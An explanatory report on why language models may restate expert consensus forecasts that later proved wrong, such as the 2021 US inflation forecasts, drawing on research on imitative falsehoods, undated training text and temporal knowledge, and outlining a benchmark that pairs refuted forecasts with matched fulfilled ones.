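# Language models repeating period-specific consensus predictions that history later refuted

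## What does it mean for a model to repeat a consensus that history refuted?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from news, books, scientific papers and web pages. Much of that text consists of forecasts and explanations that most informed people accepted at the time but that later events proved wrong. A model trained on it may repeat such a claim as settled fact. Forecasts of US inflation in 2021 are a convenient example because they were numerical, public and badly wrong.

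In February 2021, the 39 economists in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *First Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021) had a median forecast of a 2.2 percent rise in consumer prices between the last quarter of 2020 and the last quarter of 2021. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) compares that year's forecasts with the outcome. Consumer price index (CPI) inflation, measured as the average of annualised monthly changes, was 6.93 percent. Forecasts issued during the year averaged 3.89 percent for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, 3.37 percent for Blue Chip (a consensus of private forecasters), and 2.65 percent for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress.

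| Percent | First figure in 2021 | Last figure in 2021 | Average for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 2.48 (February) | 4.62 (November) | 3.89 |
| Blue Chip | 2.0 (January) | 4.6 (December) | 3.37 |
| CBO | 1.9 (February) | 3.4 (July) | 2.65 |
| Realised CPI inflation | 2.94 (January) | 8.26 (December) | 6.93 |

Stevanović points out that this is not a controlled comparison, because the sources differ in what they forecast and how far ahead. These differences can affect the figures considerably. The survey's February entry, 2.48 percent, is close to the panel's median for the current quarter (2.5) but further from its median for the year (2.2). The averages also make the forecasters look more accurate than they were at the outset, because they combine winter forecasts with autumn revisions, made when most of the year's price data were already out. The first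 column is a better record of what experts believed before the surge.

A *period consensus* is a forecast or explanation that most experts and the press accept at a given time. It becomes a *refuted consensus* once later events or evidence show it to be wrong. The definition includes a date because a consensus can change within months. Inflation of "about 2 percent" was the consensus in February 2021 but no longer in November. A consensus also need not be unanimous. In the New York Fed's household survey for February 2021, the median expectation was 4.0 percent among Americans over 60 and 3.0 percent among those under 40. Stevanović attributes this gap to the older group's experience of the 1970s.

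The forecast came with an explanation of why inflation would fall. In *Review and Outlook*, a speech he gave as chair of the Federal Reserve, Powell (2024) recalled that he and his colleagues had expected the price rises of spring 2021 to pass quickly as supply recovered and spending moved back from goods to services. Many shared this view. "The good ship Transitory was a crowded one," he said. The data fitted the explanation from April to September, when monthly core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) fell, but turned against it in October. How thoroughly events refuted the explanation depends on what "transitory" meant. Powell says that the high inflation was not transitory, but he also credits the unwinding of pandemic distortions with a large part in the later fall. The 2.2 percent forecast is the better test case because its number and date leave less room for argument.

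### Assertion and attribution

Suppose someone asks a model today how fast US prices rose in 2021. It could answer that inflation stayed close to 2 percent, that early in the year most forecasters expected about 2 percent, or that prices rose by nearly 7 percent, far more than forecasters had expected.

Only the answer that inflation stayed close to 2 percent repeats the consensus in the sense meant here. It is an *assertion*, because the model itself states the claim as true. The answer about what forecasters expected is an *attribution*. It reports what people believed at a certain date, so it remains true even if the forecast was wrong. It may still be a poor answer, but only because the user asked about prices rather than opinions.

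A model can also assert something like the old forecast without mentioning it. If it writes that a 3 percent pay rise during 2021 kept workers ahead of inflation, it implies that prices rose by less than 3 percent. But if the user asks for the outlook as it stood in February 2021, 2.2 percent is the right answer.

### Whether the model could have known

How to interpret a model's assertion depends on what the model could have learned. The *training corpus* is the text a language model learns from, and the *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which that corpus holds little or no text. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four of the company's current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026. Both dates fall more than four years after the end of 2021, when the outcome was already known, so the training corpora could easily have included the price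 data, the post-mortems and the admissions of error. If one of these models asserted the old forecast, it would be repeating a claim whose correction it could have learned.

What a model "could have" known is hard to judge from its stated cutoff, which can be well past what the model retains. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page lists one date for the model's training data and another for its "reliable" knowledge, meaning the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and dependable. The two dates are the same for that model, but they can differ. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several models with multiple-choice questions on 2,226 dated US facts, including monthly inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a stated cutoff of December 2023, did no better than chance on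 facts from after mid-2021. The whole inflation surge falls before that cutoff, yet the model knows little about the figures from the second half of 2021. The test is strict, however, because the wrong options for numerical facts are about one typical monthly change apart, so a model could fail it and still know that inflation was high.

Stated cutoff dates can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's actual knowledge may run a few months past its stated cutoff, and that developers do not publish these dates with forecasting tests in mind. A few months hardly matter for an event five years old, but they can determine whether the model could have learned the outcome of an event close to the cutoff.

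A model whose corpus ends in March 2021 was trained on the forecasts but not on how they turned out, so it can't be faulted for not knowing the outcome. If it writes that inflation will stay near 2 percent, its only fault is unwarranted certainty, because the evidence supported "most forecasters expect about 2 percent" but not a flat statement about the future. Researchers can create this situation deliberately by training a model only on text from before a chosen historical date, which produces what this report calls a *vintage model*. It also arises with every ordinary model, because some forecasts are always still open at the cutoff. For example, the training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff includes predictions about 2027.

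### Outdated facts and invented ones

Two better-known errors resemble this one. The first is the outdated fact, such as naming a former office-holder as the current one. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a cutoff of September 2022, which named Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when the governor was Shapiro. That answer was true until Wolf left office. The forecast for 2021 was never true of that year, so newer text shows that it was mistaken rather than out of date.

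The other kind of error is the invented fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes such errors as ["overconfident, plausible falsehoods"]. In its example, three popular models were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

No newspaper or catalogue had ever printed the titles that the models produced, but newspapers did print the 2 percent forecast, so a model that repeats it reproduces its sources accurately. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* covers both kinds of error. A corpus inevitably contains mistakes and half-truths, and training would lead to some false statements even if the corpus contained none. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, had already warned that the statistical methods behind these models are poorly suited to distinguishing correct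 information from incorrect.

There is some evidence that outdated and invented answers also differ in models' internal activations. Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of six models, and it separated the names of past office-holders from names that matched nobody on record. It scored between 0.89 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their questions covered only heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, so it remains open whether refuted forecasts also have a distinct activation pattern.

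### Wrong forecasts and unreasonable ones

A forecast can fail without anyone having made a mistake. If a forecaster gives each of many events an 80 percent chance, one in five should not happen. If they all happened, the forecaster was too cautious. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. *Yes, checking calibration of probability forecasts is part of Bayesian statistics* (2012) quotes Nate Silver, who explains it by asking how often it rained out of all the times you said there was a 40 percent chance.

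The *Brier score* turns this into a number. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better. Take five forecasts at 80 percent, of which four come true. Each success scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the failure scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. Someone who had declared all five events certain would have scored 0 on each success and 1 on the failure, an average of 0.20. Flat assertions amount to forecasts of 100 percent, so they would get the worse score here even though four of the five were right.

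Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. Brier's own version added the squared differences for "rain" and for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale. His worked example shows why calibration alone is not enough. It rained on three of ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on his scale. The actual forecasts, which distinguished wet periods from dry ones, scored 0.19.

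The inflation forecasters of 2021 were wrong, but judging whether they were unreasonable requires knowing how confident they were, which their median forecast of 2.2 percent doesn't show. The survey's full release, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Stronger Economic Rebound with Lower Unemployment* (2021), includes probabilities. On average, the panel gave a 0.07 percent chance, about 1 in 1,400, that core inflation would be 4 percent or more over the year, in the price index that the Federal Reserve targets. According to Powell, core inflation exceeded 5 percent by early 2022. His figure covers a slightly later period than the survey question, but if the event counts as having happened, the panel's Brier score on it is (0.0007 − 1)² = 0.9986, almost the worst possible.

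One failure is weak evidence against an 80 percent forecast and much stronger evidence against odds of 1,400 to 1, but it is still only one failure. A dozen price forecasts for the same year would not be a dozen independent tests, because a single surge would make them all wrong. Stevanović argues that the warning signs were available in real time. Supply-chain pressure had reached unprecedented levels by December 2020, and a simple statistical model, corrected using its errors from 1978–1979, gives 6.83 percent for 2021, almost exactly the realised figure. But he chose the 1970s as the comparison after the surge, when the resemblance was already known. There is a good case that the probabilities were overconfident, but a much weaker one that a sensible economist should have forecast 7 percent.

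A model that repeats the forecast as an assertion has the same problem, but worse, because it leaves out the probabilities the economists attached to their view.

### Explanations

A refuted consensus can also be about causes. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in 1982, medical opinion held that stress and lifestyle were the major causes of peptic ulcers, according to the press release announcing their Nobel Prize (Nobel Assembly, 2005). Marshall and Warren found the bacterium in almost all patients with ulcers or gastric inflammation, and treatment studies showed that ulcers stayed away only when doctors eradicated it. The Nobel Assembly attributes more than 90 percent of duodenal ulcers and up to 80 percent of gastric ulcers to the bacterium. NIDDK's *Peptic Ulcers (Stomach or Duodenal Ulcers)*, a US government guide for patients, lists the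 infection and a class of widely used painkillers as the most common causes and describes all others as uncommon or rare.

A model that tells a patient today that stress is the main cause of ulcers makes the same kind of error as one that reports 2 percent inflation for 2021. Researchers have tested models on medical advice that doctors have since reversed, but such claims can't be scored in quite the same way as forecasts. Textbook authors who blamed stress gave no probability, so a Brier score can't be calculated, and their explanation had no set date for checking it. The December price data settled the 2021 inflation figure, whereas the old view of ulcers gave way over years of biopsies and treatment studies. Anyone who tests a model on that view therefore has to decide from which year an author who still blamed stress was repeating a refuted consensus.

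## How could training on news turn a forecast into a fact?

A language model is first trained to predict text. It assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model according to the probability it gave the word that actually follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the model rated the word likely and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The calculation doesn't check the passage against the facts. When an article from February 2021 puts inflation at about 2 percent for the year, the penalty is small if the model predicted "2" and large if it predicted "7", regardless of the price data published later.

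Suppose a share f of the texts continue in one way and the rest in another, and the model gives the first continuation a probability of q. Its average penalty is

L(q) = −f ln q − (1 − f) ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q equals f. The logarithmic penalty is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. But the event it scores is the next word in a document, so it pushes the model towards calibration about what people wrote, whether or not they were right.

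### Imitative falsehoods

The standard name for the resulting errors is *imitative falsehoods*, a term from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) for false answers that have a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. The paper distinguishes them from errors caused by poor learning, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). A model that learns its training text better should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but more imitative falsehoods.

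The test had 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model, the largest version of GPT-3, answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a human participant. In most model families, the largest models were the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer about glass reflecting light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

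These scores are out of date, since the models are from 2021 or earlier. Even at the time, the scores did not measure how often models err on ordinary questions, because Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right. Some of the failures may therefore reflect odd wording rather than imitation. However, larger models did *better* on questions with the same syntax but no misconception behind them, which favours imitation as the explanation.

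Only text written later can correct a refuted forecast, whereas evidence against a superstition about mirrors was available all along. A larger model may also be better at learning which claims belong to which dates. The 2021 result therefore doesn't imply that larger models repeat more refuted forecasts.

### A thousand articles about inflation

A corpus might contain 1,000 articles, each with a sentence that begins "The inflation surge of 2021". In 900 of them, all from 2021, the sentence continues "will fade within months". In the other 100, all from later years, it continues "did not fade within months". Given only the opening words, a model that matches these frequencies will produce the forecast 90 percent of the time, for an average penalty of 0.33. If it gave the forecast a probability of 10 percent and the correction 90 percent, its average penalty would be 2.08, more than six times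 as high. Training on this corpus would therefore push the model away from the correction, even though it is the better answer.

The method of generating text can make this worse. Many systems can be set to always choose the most probable continuation, as Lin and colleagues did in their main tests. With that setting, a forecast that 90 percent of the sources in the corpus agree on appears in 100 percent of the answers.

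The result changes considerably with the details of the example:

| What the model receives, or how the corpus changes | Matching articles in which inflation fades | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words only | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Opening words and a 2021 date | 900 of 900 | 100% |
| Opening words and a later date | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| A question in the past tense | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| A question in the past tense, with 180 extra articles stating that the surge faded | 180 of 280 | 64% |
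| Opening words only, with 900 later articles instead of 100 | 900 of 1,800 | 50% |
| Opening words only, with 2,700 later articles | 900 of 3,600 | 25% |

The fourth row is perhaps the most surprising. A model that only matched frequencies would answer "Did inflation fade?" correctly, even though the forecasts outnumber the corrections nine to one, because forecasts use the future tense and reports use the past. For the model to treat the forecast as a fact, some text has to state it as though it had already come true. This could easily have happened in mid-2021, when core inflation was falling and a journalist could reasonably have written that the surge was fading or over. In the example, just over 100 such articles would outweigh the corrections.

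Real models do much more than count matching sentences. They can answer questions that no article posed, so what they learn from one wording carries over to others. This could lead a model to state the forecast as something that happened, but it could equally lead the model to include the correction when asked about the outlook. Chatbots are also trained further after next-word prediction, which can change their answers again. The example shows what the basic training objective favours and which features of real text are worth checking.

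### Text without usable dates

A model can separate the 900 articles from the 100 by date only if it can tell when each was written. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) point out that training generally ignores document dates. A model may read that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and that he plays for the Lakers, with no indication that the statements belong to different years. Dhingra and colleagues call the result "averaging", in which the model has low confidence in any of the correct answers.

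Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, measured the effect with about 20,000 questions from Wikipedia tables whose answers had changed at least five times or so since 2000. They mainly tested Llama 2, a Meta model that is now several generations old. Its training text ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. It scored 17.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers for 2022. When the researchers instead compared each reply with the answers for every year since 2000 and kept the best match, the score was 55.9, so much of what the model got wrong for 2022 was correct for another year.

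These were outdated facts, but the same confusion could affect refuted forecasts. A correction always comes after the forecast it corrects, so a model that favours information from 2019 when its training text runs to 2022 tends to miss later corrections.

*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a study at the US Federal Reserve, comes closer to the inflation example. Crane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 Anthropic model, for historical US economic statistics without access to search. Government statisticians publish a first estimate of each quarter's growth in gross domestic product (GDP) and later revise it, often more than once. The researchers asked for the first estimate in some prompts and the fully revised figure in others, then calculated which mixture of the two published series best matched the model's answers for 1980 to 2019. The best match was 59 percent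 revised and 41 percent first estimate when they asked for revised figures, and 66 percent first estimate and 34 percent revised when they asked for first estimates. The instruction changed the proportions, but the answers still mixed the two series. Crane and colleagues suggest that missing date stamps are one reason, since a passage about GDP doesn't always show whether it was written days or years after the quarter ended.

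The same model recalled consumer price inflation very closely, with a typical error of 0.15 percentage points for the 2010s, against 1.07 points for GDP growth. It was less accurate for series that jump around from quarter to quarter. There is therefore good reason to doubt that inflation forecasts and outcomes blend in the same way. If they did, a model might put inflation in 2021 at 4 or 5 percent, between the forecast and the outcome, and a test that looked only for the original 2.2 percent forecast would miss the error.

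The study also found signs that later information affected the model's estimates for earlier dates. Crane and colleagues told the model to ignore everything after a given quarter, then compared its error for that quarter with the next quarter's surprise, the gap between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. The two were related, though only after adjusting for past and expected growth, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. They also asked the model to pose as a forecaster at past dates. Its "forecasts" were only modestly less accurate than its estimates with full hindsight, and often somewhat more accurate than the professionals' forecasts. This kind of leakage would make a model *less* likely to repeat a refuted consensus, because information about the outcome would be mixed into its picture of the period.

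### The share of documents on each side

The toy example implies that the proportion of articles on each side matters more than their number. Multiplying both the forecasts and the corrections by ten would leave the answer unchanged. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) could check something similar in *Diagnosing our datasets* because they used models with public training corpora. They chose 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as that vaccines cause autism, and searched the corpora for documents in which the key terms appear close together. GPT-4o then classified samples of these documents as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither.

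In the two models for which Jia and colleagues compared the measures, answers about a claim tracked the share of supporting documents, among those that took a side, better than the raw count. In Dolma, the corpus behind a model called OLMo, an estimated 46,000 documents supported a link between vaccines and autism, but their share was only 31 percent. About 330 documents supported magnet therapy for arthritis, and their share was 66 percent. For the claim that fluoride in drinking water causes cancer, the share was 61 percent. None of the three models with public corpora generated a denial of the magnet or fluoride claim.

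This fits the frequency explanation, but 12 claims is a very small sample, and a correlation can't show that the documents caused the answers. The claims also come from different kinds of sources than a refuted consensus does. Jia and colleagues traced the supporting documents mainly to commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and recommend better filtering of training data. Filtering out unreliable publishers would do little about the inflation forecast, which came from the central bank's survey and the country's best-regarded economists.

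The wording of the question also mattered. Four general-purpose models supported the false claim in 10 percent of their answers when Jia and colleagues asked directly whether there was evidence for it, and in 31 percent when the question took the claim for granted. All four correctly answered that no reliable evidence shows that chelation therapy treats cancer. But when asked *how* it treats cancer, one replied that doctors use it for that purpose. "Why did inflation fade so quickly after the spring of 2021?" also takes a false claim for granted, so anyone testing models on old forecasts should expect it to produce more errors than a neutral question.

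### Lost hedges and changed tenses

Forecasts usually come with qualifications, such as that economists "expect" a figure or that a price rise "may" prove temporary. If a model omits these words when it restates a claim, it presents someone's prediction as fact.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found that models often omit comparable qualifications when they summarise. The researchers compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original scientific texts, checking whether the summaries turned results about a specific group into general claims, past-tense findings into present-tense ones, or descriptions into recommendations. In one case, a trial had found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. In the summary, this became the general claim that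 coffee "does not significantly increase" such heartbeats.

When asked simply for a summary, GPT-4 Turbo changed past-tense findings to the present tense in 41 of 200 summaries, and Claude 2 did so in 10. Among newer models, Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions of 71 out of 100 medical abstracts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened those of 14. Overall, telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Expert-written summaries of full medical articles, by contrast, did not differ significantly from the originals.

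Peters and Chin-Yee tested how models summarize texts they are given, not what they learn in training, and the texts reported completed research instead of forecasts. Changing "did not" to "does not" is also a smaller step than changing "will" to "did". Their results may still be relevant here for two reasons, neither of which they tested. A model might drop "forecasters expected" when it draws on what it learned in training, much as it drops "in this trial" from a text it is summarizing. Or people might publish summaries that omit these qualifiers, which would then enter the next model's training corpus as plain statements of fact, like the 180 extra articles in the toy example.

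Source texts may also be losing hedges before any model restates them. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared machine-learning papers from before and after ChatGPT's release and found 23 percent less hedging in the later ones. It did not examine news or how training on such papers affects a model.

### Supplying the missing dates

If missing dates are the main problem, models should improve when researchers supply them. Dhingra and colleagues trained two versions of the same model on the same news articles from 2010 to 2018. They put the year of publication in front of each passage for one version, as in "year: 2014", and left it out for the other. They tested both on facts that change over time.

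The dated version scored slightly higher than the undated one, with 29.6 against 28.1 for 2010 to 2018 and 22.2 against 19.8 for 2019 and 2020, years neither had trained on. Asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the undated version answered Janet Yellen, while the dated one correctly answered Jerome Powell. Asked who led the British government in 2011, the undated version answered Theresa May, who took office five years later, while the dated one correctly answered David Cameron. The undated version thus named both earlier and later officeholders, favouring whichever name was more prominent in the corpus. Some of the dated version's advantage may come from the questions rather than the training, since only that version took the year as an input.

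A publication date is also a crude label for what an article says. Dhingra and colleagues note that articles discuss past and scheduled future events, and that only 3.9 percent of the sentences in their corpus name a year between 2010 and 2018. This is a serious limitation for forecasts, because an article from February 2021 about inflation over the coming year and one from December 2021 about the inflation that had occurred would both carry the label "2021". To distinguish them, a model would need finer dates and some way to tell which period each statement refers to.

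Zhao and colleagues left the training text unchanged but ended each question with "as of year y, the answer is" and put five examples with answers from the chosen year before it. This raised Llama 2's score for 2022 from 17.2 to 27.4. Further training on a few thousand questions with their 2022 answers had almost the same effect (27.9), even when the test questions contained no date. The gain did not depend on how closely the test questions resembled the training questions, which suggests that the model already held many of the newer facts but had been failing to select them. Yet the researchers could still align the model best to 2019. They believe that the corpus contained too little text about the most recent facts, in which case adding a date would not bring out a correction that rarely appeared in the training text.

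Even a model trained with dates may give them too little weight. In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) took a model trained on undated text and trained it further on 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019, with the year marked at the start of each document. When they gave it a sentence about a speech by the president, with the name left blank, it filled in "Obama" whichever year they used.

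Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

P(name | sentence, year) = P(name | sentence) × P(year | name, sentence) / P(year | sentence)

The first term on the right is the probability of the name when the year is unknown. If one name dominates the undated text, this probability can outweigh what the model has learned about dates. Duderstadt and Helm replaced it with equal probabilities for the four most likely names, and the model's answers then followed each president's time in office.

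In the inflation example, the odds without a date are 9 to 1 in favour of the forecast. Suppose the model has learned that the date 2023 is eight times as likely to accompany the correction as the forecast. Adding that date changes the odds to 9 to 8, so the forecast still has a probability of 53 percent. If the two had started out equally likely, the correction would have a probability of 89 percent. A model can therefore learn a lot about dates and still repeat the forecast.

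Duderstadt and Helm's model is small, and they did not test which parts of their design were necessary. Their correction also requires a short list of possible answers, which a chatbot doesn't have when it replies to an open question. Dates can only help a model find the right period. The model would also need text from after the event to determine that the period's forecast was wrong.

### Predicting when a claim will expire

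A model without reliable dates could still learn which kinds of claim go out of date. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained a separate system to predict how long a fact will remain true. They used its predictions to adjust the confidence of a question-answering model that had learned answers from 2018 and was given questions asked in 2021. They multiplied the model's confidence in each answer by the predicted probability that the fact would stay true for more than those three years.

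They measured the result by *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. It fell from 0.265 to 0.131. Much of this improvement came from general caution, since lowering every answer's confidence by the same amount reduced the error to 0.180. The test was small, with 322 questions, and the model gave the same answers as before, but with less confidence.

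Many forecasts are easier to handle in one respect, because they include a date by which they should come true. But the passing of that date doesn't show whether the forecast was right. A model that discounted all forecasts past their date equally would also become less confident about the ones that came true.

### Where the error should be most common

If the balance of text explains much of this behaviour, the behaviour should be strongest for forecasts that failed shortly before the knowledge cutoff. Suppose that newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the failure of the forecast in the toy example. A corpus that ends after one month contains nine forecasts for every correction. After nine months there are equal numbers of each, and after two years the forecasts make up only 27 percent of the total. Crane and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 3.5's recall of economic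 data. For most of the series, errors roughly doubled over the year before the model's cutoff, though the samples were small. One explanation they suggest is that news reports appear at once, while books and academic papers about the same events follow months or years later. In the extreme case, the cutoff comes before the outcome, and researchers can study this directly with vintage models.

Models should also repeat a failed forecast more often when its failure drew little attention. They should be less likely to repeat the inflation forecast of 2021, because its failure led to years of news coverage, research and public admissions of error. A wrong forecast about a minor commodity or a regional housing market may have appeared in dozens of articles without anyone writing about it again. Most of the text about it would then still support it, however long ago it failed.

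Some findings already don't fit well with the idea that models repeat whichever claim appears most often in their training text. Models tend to reproduce current medical guidance more accurately than the guidance it replaced, although the older advice had longer to accumulate text. Forecasts allow a cleaner check, because the date of the failure is known and researchers can count the articles that reported it. If a current model stated as fact that US inflation was about 2 percent in 2021, after five years of articles about how wrong that forecast was, the amount of text supporting each figure would be a poor explanation.

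## How can old forecasts with known outcomes be used to measure it?

No published study appears to have compared how often models assert forecasts that failed with how often they assert similar forecasts that came true. The test described here combines methods from research on forecasting, medical evidence and hedging that nobody has yet tried together.

The nearest evidence comes from tests of whether models can predict the future. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) asked models whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models put the probability between 0.72 and 0.99, in line with an industry consensus well above that figure, but the film fell short. Some models had found pessimistic forecasts but treated them as remote possibilities. The models clearly followed a mistaken consensus, but they had no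 way of knowing the outcome, and a single failure doesn't show whether they follow wrong forecasts as readily as right ones. A test of whether models repeat refuted predictions needs outcomes they could have learned and successful forecasts for comparison.

Suppose that most economists once expected US unemployment to average less than 6 percent over the following year, and it averaged 8 percent. Turning this into a test item takes six steps:

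1. Collect the forecast from a dated source published before anyone knew the outcome.
2. Establish that it was the consensus, using a rule fixed in advance, such as agreement among at least three quarters of a panel.
3. Record the outcome from an official source, and drop the item if the outcome is ambiguous.
4. Find a *matched control forecast*, meaning one of the same period, subject and confidence that came true.
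5. Ask the model a neutral question about what happened, such as what the unemployment rate was in that year.
6. Code the answer as an assertion of the consensus, an attribution, a hedge or the correct outcome.

The outcome should come several years before the model's stated cutoff, because models often have little information about the last part of their training period. Researchers can't tell from a correct answer alone how the model reached it, so they need to check separately for lookahead bias.

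### The difference between two rates

The main measure is the rate at which the model asserts the consensus where it came true, minus the rate at which it does so where events refuted it. Take a test with 120 fulfilled forecasts and 80 refuted ones. If a model asserts 96 of the fulfilled forecasts and 52 of the refuted ones, the result is

96/120 − 52/80 = 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15

A model that knew every outcome and always stated it would score 1. A score of 0.15 means the model was only slightly more likely to state a forecast as fact if it had come true than if it had not.

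Very different models can have the same score:

| Model | Fulfilled forecasts asserted | Refuted forecasts asserted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every consensus | 120 of 120 (1.00) | 80 of 80 (1.00) | 0 |
| Hedges every answer | 0 of 120 (0) | 0 of 80 (0) | 0 |
| Worked example | 96 of 120 (0.80) | 52 of 80 (0.65) | 0.15 |
| Seldom commits itself, but never wrongly | 18 of 120 (0.15) | 0 of 80 (0) | 0.15 |
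| Always states the outcome | 120 of 120 (1.00) | 0 of 80 (0) | 1.00 |

The model that repeats every forecast and the one that hedges on every forecast both score zero, because neither treats true and false forecasts differently, even though the first makes 80 false statements and the second makes none. Reports of the difference should therefore include both rates. The rate for refuted forecasts isn't enough by itself, since a low figure could mean that the model has learned the outcomes or that it rarely makes definite claims.

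Two hundred forecasts also give a fairly imprecise result. If they were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.80 × 0.20/120 + 0.65 × 0.35/80) ≈ 0.065

and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.28. In practice the uncertainty is larger, because a single recession can refute dozens of forecasts at once. Asking each question ten times would show how much a model's answers vary, but it wouldn't add any forecasts.

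### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

The survey that supplied the 2021 inflation forecast is probably the best source of economic items. It began in the fourth quarter of 1968 and had run 232 times by the third quarter of 2026. Each survey covers the current quarter, the next four quarters, and the current and following years. It has included unemployment, industrial production and housing starts from the beginning, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation*, and consumer price inflation since 1981, according to the bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The *Frequently Asked Questions* also states that forecasters give the probability that output will shrink in each quarter but never the probability of a recession, so "most forecasters expected no recession" would be the tester's own inference.

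For many variables, the archive gives the 25th and 75th percentiles of the panel's forecasts, which makes it easy to check for a consensus. If the 75th percentile for unemployment is 5.9 percent, at least three quarters of the panel expected a rate below 6 percent. Percentiles don't show how certain the forecasters were, but for some variables the survey's probability questions would help find control forecasts made with similar confidence.

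The forecasts probably reflect what the economists believed. Croushore and Stark (2019), in *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, discuss research by the economist Owen Lamont, who found signs that some forecasters in a *Business Week* survey made extreme predictions, possibly for publicity. Stark applied the same method to the Philadelphia survey, which never links a forecast to a name, and found no such pattern.

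The early surveys are less reliable for this purpose. The panel shrank from more than 50 members at first to fewer than 20 by 1988 (Philadelphia Fed, 1993), so agreement among three quarters of it could mean only 14 people. It had grown back to 32 forecasters by the *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Philadelphia Fed, 2026). The exact timing of surveys before 1990 is also uncertain. This could matter for forecasts about the current quarter, since some of the data may already have been out, but it matters little for forecasts about the next year.

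### Forecasting platforms and tournaments

On forecasting platforms, users give probabilities for events with a fixed deadline. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) used 464 questions from the platform Metaculus. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) used 692 resolved events from GleanGen, a market where more than 2,000 Google employees trade a virtual currency on what will happen. The events covered Covid-19, finance, technology and miscellaneous subjects. The median number of predictions per event was about 100, and many events resolved at the end of 2022. A tester could treat any crowd probability above 80 percent or below 20 percent as a consensus.

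Pratt and colleagues describe one earlier collection of forecasting questions as obsolete for measuring forecasting ability, because newer models may have learned the answers. The same collection could be ideal for testing whether models repeat refuted forecasts, since a model should have had a chance to learn both the forecast and the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that forecasts from forecasting platforms may themselves be in a model's training data, which makes comparisons between models and people unfair but would be useful for this test.

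The platforms' users are not necessarily experts, and their questions favour subjects that competitive forecasters enjoy. A tester would need contemporary news coverage to show that the press shared the crowd's view. Most GleanGen events also resolved "No", which can make a forecaster look better than it is. If 90 of 100 events don't happen and someone gives every event a 10 percent chance, the Brier score is 0.09, which looks very good. Pratt and colleagues corrected for this by scoring the two kinds of event separately and averaging the scores. The forecaster would then score 0.81 for the events that happened and 0.01 for those that didn't. The average is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

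Questions with distant deadlines cause a different problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one collection had resolved early, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. If the crowd had thought this unlikely, the question could already be used as a refuted forecast. But a similar question on which the crowd was right couldn't be used as a control until 2036. The simplest solution is to use only questions whose deadlines have passed.

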